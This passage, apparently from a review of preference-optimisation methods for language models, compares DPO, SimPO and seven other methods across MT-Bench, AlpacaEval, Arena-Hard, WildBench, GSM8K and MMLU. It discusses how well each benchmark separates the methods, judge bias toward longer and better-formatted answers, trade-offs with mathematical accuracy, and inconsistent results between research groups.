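| 1,000 examples v tuned Gemma-2-9B (Kaur and colleagues) | AlpacaEval +2.4 | WildBench −8.4; GSM8K −8.3 | training data; no judge on GSM8K |
| SFT on 6,000 examples v tuned Llama-3.1-8B (Bhaskar and colleagues) | AlpacaEval −5.3 | WildBench −3.6; Arena-Hard v2 0.0 | training data; same base model and tests |
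| SFT on 6,000 examples v the same SFT plus reinforcement learning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | AlpacaEval −19.9 | WildBench −43.8; Arena-Hard v2 −11.2 | about 7,500 extra prompts and a reward model; same base model and tests |

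## Do harder prompts separate preference-optimisation methods from one another?

Arena-Hard's prompts separate preference-optimisation methods far better than MT-Bench's do, but only somewhat better than AlpacaEval's easier prompts. Preference optimisation starts from a model that already behaves as an assistant and mostly changes the style of its answers, which a judge can notice even on an easy prompt. The methods also differ widely on mathematics problems with known answers, where the methods the judge prefers often score worst.

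### Nine methods from the same starting model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared DPO, their own method SimPO and seven others. DPO and SimPO both train on pairs of answers and minimise a loss of the same form:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) − γ)

Here σ is the logistic function and r is an answer's score, computed from π, the probability that the model gives that answer. DPO uses r = β log(π / π_ref) with γ = 0, where π_ref is the answer's probability under a frozen reference copy of the model and β is a scaling constant. Training increases π / π_ref for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. SimPO uses r = (β / length) log π, which is proportional to the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and sets γ as the target margin between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's.

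Meng and colleagues left the reference model out of SimPO's reward because text generation uses only the trained model's own probabilities. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs.

They ran all nine methods in four settings. In two, they started from the Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B base models, fine-tuned each on public conversations (SFT), and then trained on an existing set of answer pairs. In the other two, they started from the developers' own tuned versions. Each of those models wrote five answers to every training prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for every method, so poor tuning of a competing method is less likely to explain the differences.

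The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the nine methods, with the starting model's score in brackets.

| Starting model | MT-Bench (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.9–8.3 (8.1) | 25.8–33.8% (22.3%) | 26.9–44.7% (26.0%) |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 7.0–7.8 (6.6) | 5.8–23.4% (3.3%) | 10.8–22.0% (6.2%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.5–7.8 (7.5) | 16.1–22.6% (12.6%) | 20.3–32.1% (17.1%) |
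| Mistral-7B after SFT | 6.7–7.4 (6.3) | 5.6–16.6% (1.3%) | 9.8–21.5% (8.4%) |

Meng and colleagues conclude that MT-Bench has "poor separability" and suggest that the small differences in scores may be random, but they give no error bars for the scores. The earlier estimate was that two scores must differ by more than about 0.6 to be separated, so MT-Bench would not separate any of the nine methods from one another in either Instruct setting. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO scored 8.0 on MT-Bench, slightly below the original model, although its AlpacaEval win rate was nearly 19 points higher.

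With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the nine scores from Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell to between 6.7 and 7.0 but stayed just as close together, so a ceiling near 10 can't explain much of the clustering.

### A wider spread on easier prompts

In three of the four settings, the methods' scores covered a wider range on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard, although the ranges were almost equal for Mistral-7B after SFT. For methods starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the range was 17.8 points on AlpacaEval and 8.0 on Arena-Hard. If easy prompts always hid differences between assistants, the range should have been wider on Arena-Hard.

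A wide range of scores doesn't guarantee high separability, because the scores may also be noisier. The appendix gives standard errors of 0.9 to 1.4 points for the nine methods' raw AlpacaEval win rates, and 95% intervals for Arena-Hard that extend about 1 to 2 points on each side. The nine methods make 36 pairs in each of the four settings, or 144 in all. Arena-Hard's intervals separate 71 of these pairs, and AlpacaEval's raw win rates separate about 55. But in the Llama-3-8B-Instruct setting, AlpacaEval separates 18 of the 36 pairs and Arena-Hard separates 15.

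Meng and colleagues give no error for the length-controlled win rates. If that error is similar to the one for the raw win rates, the length-controlled rates separate about 60 pairs, so Arena-Hard's lead is small. Arena-Hard's intervals may also be too narrow, as noted earlier. For the models that started from SFT, a few scores differ between the main results and the appendix. These counts use the appendix because it has the intervals.

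In the study by Li and colleagues, both benchmarks separated more than four-fifths of pairs among well-known models. They separate a much smaller share here because the nine models in each setting share a starting point and are more alike.

The two benchmarks also rank the methods differently in some settings. For models trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top four methods are the same on both benchmarks, in the same order. For those trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correlation between the two rankings is close to zero. CPO ranks first on Arena-Hard but eighth on length-controlled AlpacaEval. R-DPO, a version of DPO that discourages long answers, ranks second on AlpacaEval and last on Arena-Hard.

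Length probably explains part of this. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favoured them because its scoring didn't penalise length. R-DPO's answers on Arena-Hard were the shortest of the nine methods. But IPO's answers were also long, yet it scored poorly, so length wasn't the only influence.

### What an easy prompt can pick up

One AlpacaEval prompt is "what language does argentina people speak". The SimPO model trained from Llama-3-8B after SFT answers in one sentence that they speak Spanish. The one trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct names the dialect, then adds a numbered list on its pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues present the second answer as better because it is more detailed and better formatted.

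Both responses get the main answer right, so a preference between them depends on how much more the user wanted to read. The longer response also mistakenly suggests that Argentines may pronounce *c* and *z* with a "sh" sound, which in that dialect belongs to *ll* and *y*. On a prompt this easy, a model is most likely to make mistakes in the extra detail, and a judge that favours detail may still reward the longer response.

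In another example, a user asks how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model gives one long list, and the SimPO model groups similar advice under headings. The researchers again prefer SimPO's answer for its structure.

These hand-picked examples suggest why AlpacaEval can separate preference methods but reveals little about their effect on reasoning. Each method trains a model towards answers that a reward model scores highly. If that training changes how the model presents its answers, the change appears on nearly every prompt, and hundreds of easy prompts are enough to measure it. But a difference in mathematical ability appears only on the few prompts that need mathematics.

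People may value those habits too. Meng and colleagues also applied SimPO to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it and submitted the result to Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes moved it from 36th place to 25th. It became the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The improvement on the judged benchmarks therefore did not come only from GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, though visitors who vote for the better-presented answer may have the same bias.

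### An 8-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter one

On AlpacaEval, the SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This result is hard to believe, and Lin and colleagues checked it on WildBench.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO version of it | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
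| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 22.9% | 44.7% | 34.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6% | 33.8% | 41.1% |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

SimPO improved the small model on every benchmark, but the small model still scored below the large one on both harder sets. The 6.5-point gap in WB-Score is only about 0.3 points on the judge's original scale of 1 to 10. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 points, as earlier for MT-Bench, that gap is more than three standard errors of the difference with 1,024 tasks. With MT-Bench's 160 ratings, the same gap would be about one and a half standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

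Lin and colleagues found the two models comparable on information-seeking and creative tasks. They conclude that AlpacaEval underestimates Llama-3-70B-Instruct partly because of its choice of tasks and partly because of weaknesses in its instructions to the judge. Most AlpacaEval prompts ask for information, so the mix of tasks could make the models look equal, but it can't easily explain a 10-point lead for the smaller model. That lead may also come from the judge's instructions, or from prompts easier than any that WildBench kept.

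This reversal is the best evidence in the SimPO comparisons that harder prompts can correct a ranking. However, the two models differ in size as well as training, so the reversal doesn't show that harder prompts rank preference methods more accurately when every method starts from the same model.

### Mathematics and knowledge tests

The same methods compare differently on tests with known answers. The table lists all nine methods, each starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in order of AlpacaEval score. The last two columns give accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

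| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 8.0 | 50.7% | 65.6% |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 33.1% | 8.0 | 43.9% | 66.7% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 8.0 | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 30.5% | 8.3 | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 26.4% | 8.2 | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| RRHF | 31.3% | 26.5% | 7.9 | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| CPO | 28.9% | 28.8% | 8.0 | 67.4% | 67.1% |
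| ORPO | 28.5% | 25.8% | 8.0 | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 26.2% | 8.1 | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| Starting model | 26.0% | 22.3% | 8.1 | 68.7% | 67.1% |

All nine methods lowered the GSM8K score, and the three with the highest AlpacaEval scores lowered it most, by 18 to 25 points. The rank correlation with GSM8K is −0.85 for AlpacaEval and −0.65 for Arena-Hard. Nine methods are too few to show that Arena-Hard is less misleading about mathematics, but methods that scored higher on its harder prompts still tended to score lower on GSM8K. Knowledge scores hardly changed, and all nine methods improved on the starting model on TruthfulQA.

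The four methods that kept most of their mathematical ability (RRHF, CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF) all add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answer. Meng and colleagues tested the effect of this term using a later set of training pairs labelled by a stronger reward model. Adding it to SimPO raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, so a developer choosing by AlpacaEval would pick the version that is worse at arithmetic.

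The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, had a similar effect. Meng and colleagues trained three SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that differed only in learning rate and tested them, without giving worked examples, on mathematics and knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
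| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The middle version gained 18.6 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.5 in mathematics. Doubling its learning rate added another 9.1 points on AlpacaEval but lowered scores by about 20 points in mathematics and 7 in knowledge. The AlpacaEval gap between the versions with the lowest and highest learning rates is three-quarters of the range across the nine methods trained on the same pairs. Comparisons of preference methods therefore depend heavily on the learning rate researchers choose for each model.

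Preference optimisation doesn't always lower mathematics scores. SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B-it's AlpacaEval score from 51.1% to 72.4% and its Arena-Hard score from 40.8% to 59.1%, while its GSM8K score stayed at about 88%. For Mistral-7B after SFT, ORPO raised the GSM8K score from 28.1% to 42.2%. Meng and colleagues warn that some declines may come partly from a mismatch in the test's chat template.

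A later study, *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), supports that caution about DPO. In it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.3% on GSM8K before preference optimisation, 76.4% after DPO and 56.6% after SimPO. The large drop after DPO in the earlier study was therefore probably due to that study's training or test settings. Scores dropped after SimPO in all of these tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least with the settings that gave SimPO its best chat scores.

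WildBench's mathematics results are harder to reconcile with GSM8K. Lin and colleagues found that SimPO improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct in every task category, including mathematics and data analysis, although the version with the same AlpacaEval score had lost 18 points on GSM8K. WildBench's users may ask for explanations or analysis that SimPO did improve. The judge may also have rewarded clearer presentation and missed wrong calculations, as expected under the third explanation of reported parity.

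### DPO and online RLHF

All nine methods work offline, learning from answer pairs collected before training starts. In online RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a reward model scores them. Meng and colleagues left a comparison between SimPO and PPO, the usual online algorithm, to future work, so their results can't show whether DPO falls behind online RLHF mainly in mathematics and coding.

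Preference-optimisation methods may differ more on mathematics than on easy chat prompts. A preference loss depends on the gap between two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this likelihood displacement and associates it with pairs of similar answers. Mathematics produces many such pairs, like "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", which differ by a single token. Lowering the probability of both answers would do little harm to a travel recommendation but could make a calculation wrong.

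An online method can reward a newly written correct answer without pairing it with a similar wrong one. This might protect mathematical ability, but only if the reward model recognises correct answers. The RLHF-style training by Bhaskar and colleagues, described in the previous section, raised judged chat scores far more than knowledge scores, so online training doesn't by itself guarantee a matching gain in ability. But they compared it with SFT, so we can infer little about DPO from the result.

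### Current practice

Researchers still test new preference methods on the same three benchmarks: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues used all three to test a method that learns a threshold for each prompt, so that good answers should score above it and bad ones below it. They included MT-Bench mainly so that readers could compare their results with earlier work, and they consider the other two more trustworthy.

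Their reason is that the same model often received different scores on the same MT-Bench question. In their one published example, GPT-4 gave a 5 in one run and a 4 in another. They don't say whether GPT-4 judged the same answer twice or the model wrote a new one, so either the judge or the model could have caused the change. They also don't report exactly how often scores changed.

A single changed rating moves an average of 160 ratings by less than 0.01, but many small changes can add up. If random variation between runs gave every rating a standard deviation of 1 point, the average scores of two equally good models could easily differ by 0.2 points, which is half the range among the nine methods trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues evaluated SimPO three times on AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage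 points.

Benchmarks can disagree with each other even when each gives stable scores on repeated runs. When Wang and colleagues removed a constant from their own method and retrained Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 23.1% to 17.6%, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. They take this as a sign that preference optimisation needs better benchmarks.

Results also change between research groups. With the stronger reward model's labels, Meng and colleagues found SimPO slightly ahead of DPO on Arena-Hard (36.5% against 35.2%), while Wang and colleagues found it well behind (27.7% against 33.9%). Wang and colleagues attribute the differences from the published scores to the version of GPT used as the judge, but their DPO model had also kept its mathematical ability, so the trained models probably differed too. Their figures for five other methods exactly match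 those of Meng and colleagues, so their comparison apparently combines scores from different judge versions.

Pang and colleagues provide a closer check because they downloaded the models Meng's group had released, generated new answers and judged them with GPT-4.1. The table compares the models trained with DPO and SimPO, both starting from Llama-3-8B after SFT.

| Benchmark and study | DPO | SimPO |
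|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Meng and colleagues | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Pang and colleagues | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Arena-Hard: Meng and colleagues | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Arena-Hard, counting ties as half a win: Pang and colleagues | 31.2% | 32.5% |

SimPO's lead reversed on AlpacaEval and nearly disappeared on Arena-Hard, so harder prompts did not preserve it. The change of judge may not be the only cause. The released Mistral ORPO model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.8 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge to 2.7 with GPT-4.1, a much larger drop than DPO's or SimPO's. This suggests that something went wrong when the model generated its new answers, and similar faults could have affected other models less visibly.

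The study's main purpose was to test MixDPO, which applies DPO to pairs where one answer is clearly better and SFT to close ones. Pang and colleagues claim that it consistently improves on DPO across the three benchmarks. Starting from Llama-3-8B, MixDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval (14.4% against 9.4%) and MT-Bench (6.17 against 5.94), but it did worse on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard (26.3% against 31.2%), which a reader of only the AlpacaEval result would miss.

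Averages can hide such disagreements. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used all three benchmarks to test a method that adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair. Its main comparison averages AlpacaEval's raw win rate, its length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard's win rate, so AlpacaEval's easier prompts make up two-thirds of the average. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method improved on SimPO by about 7 points on each AlpacaEval measure but only 2.2 on Arena-Hard, where confidence intervals for similar models extended 1 to 2 points on each side.
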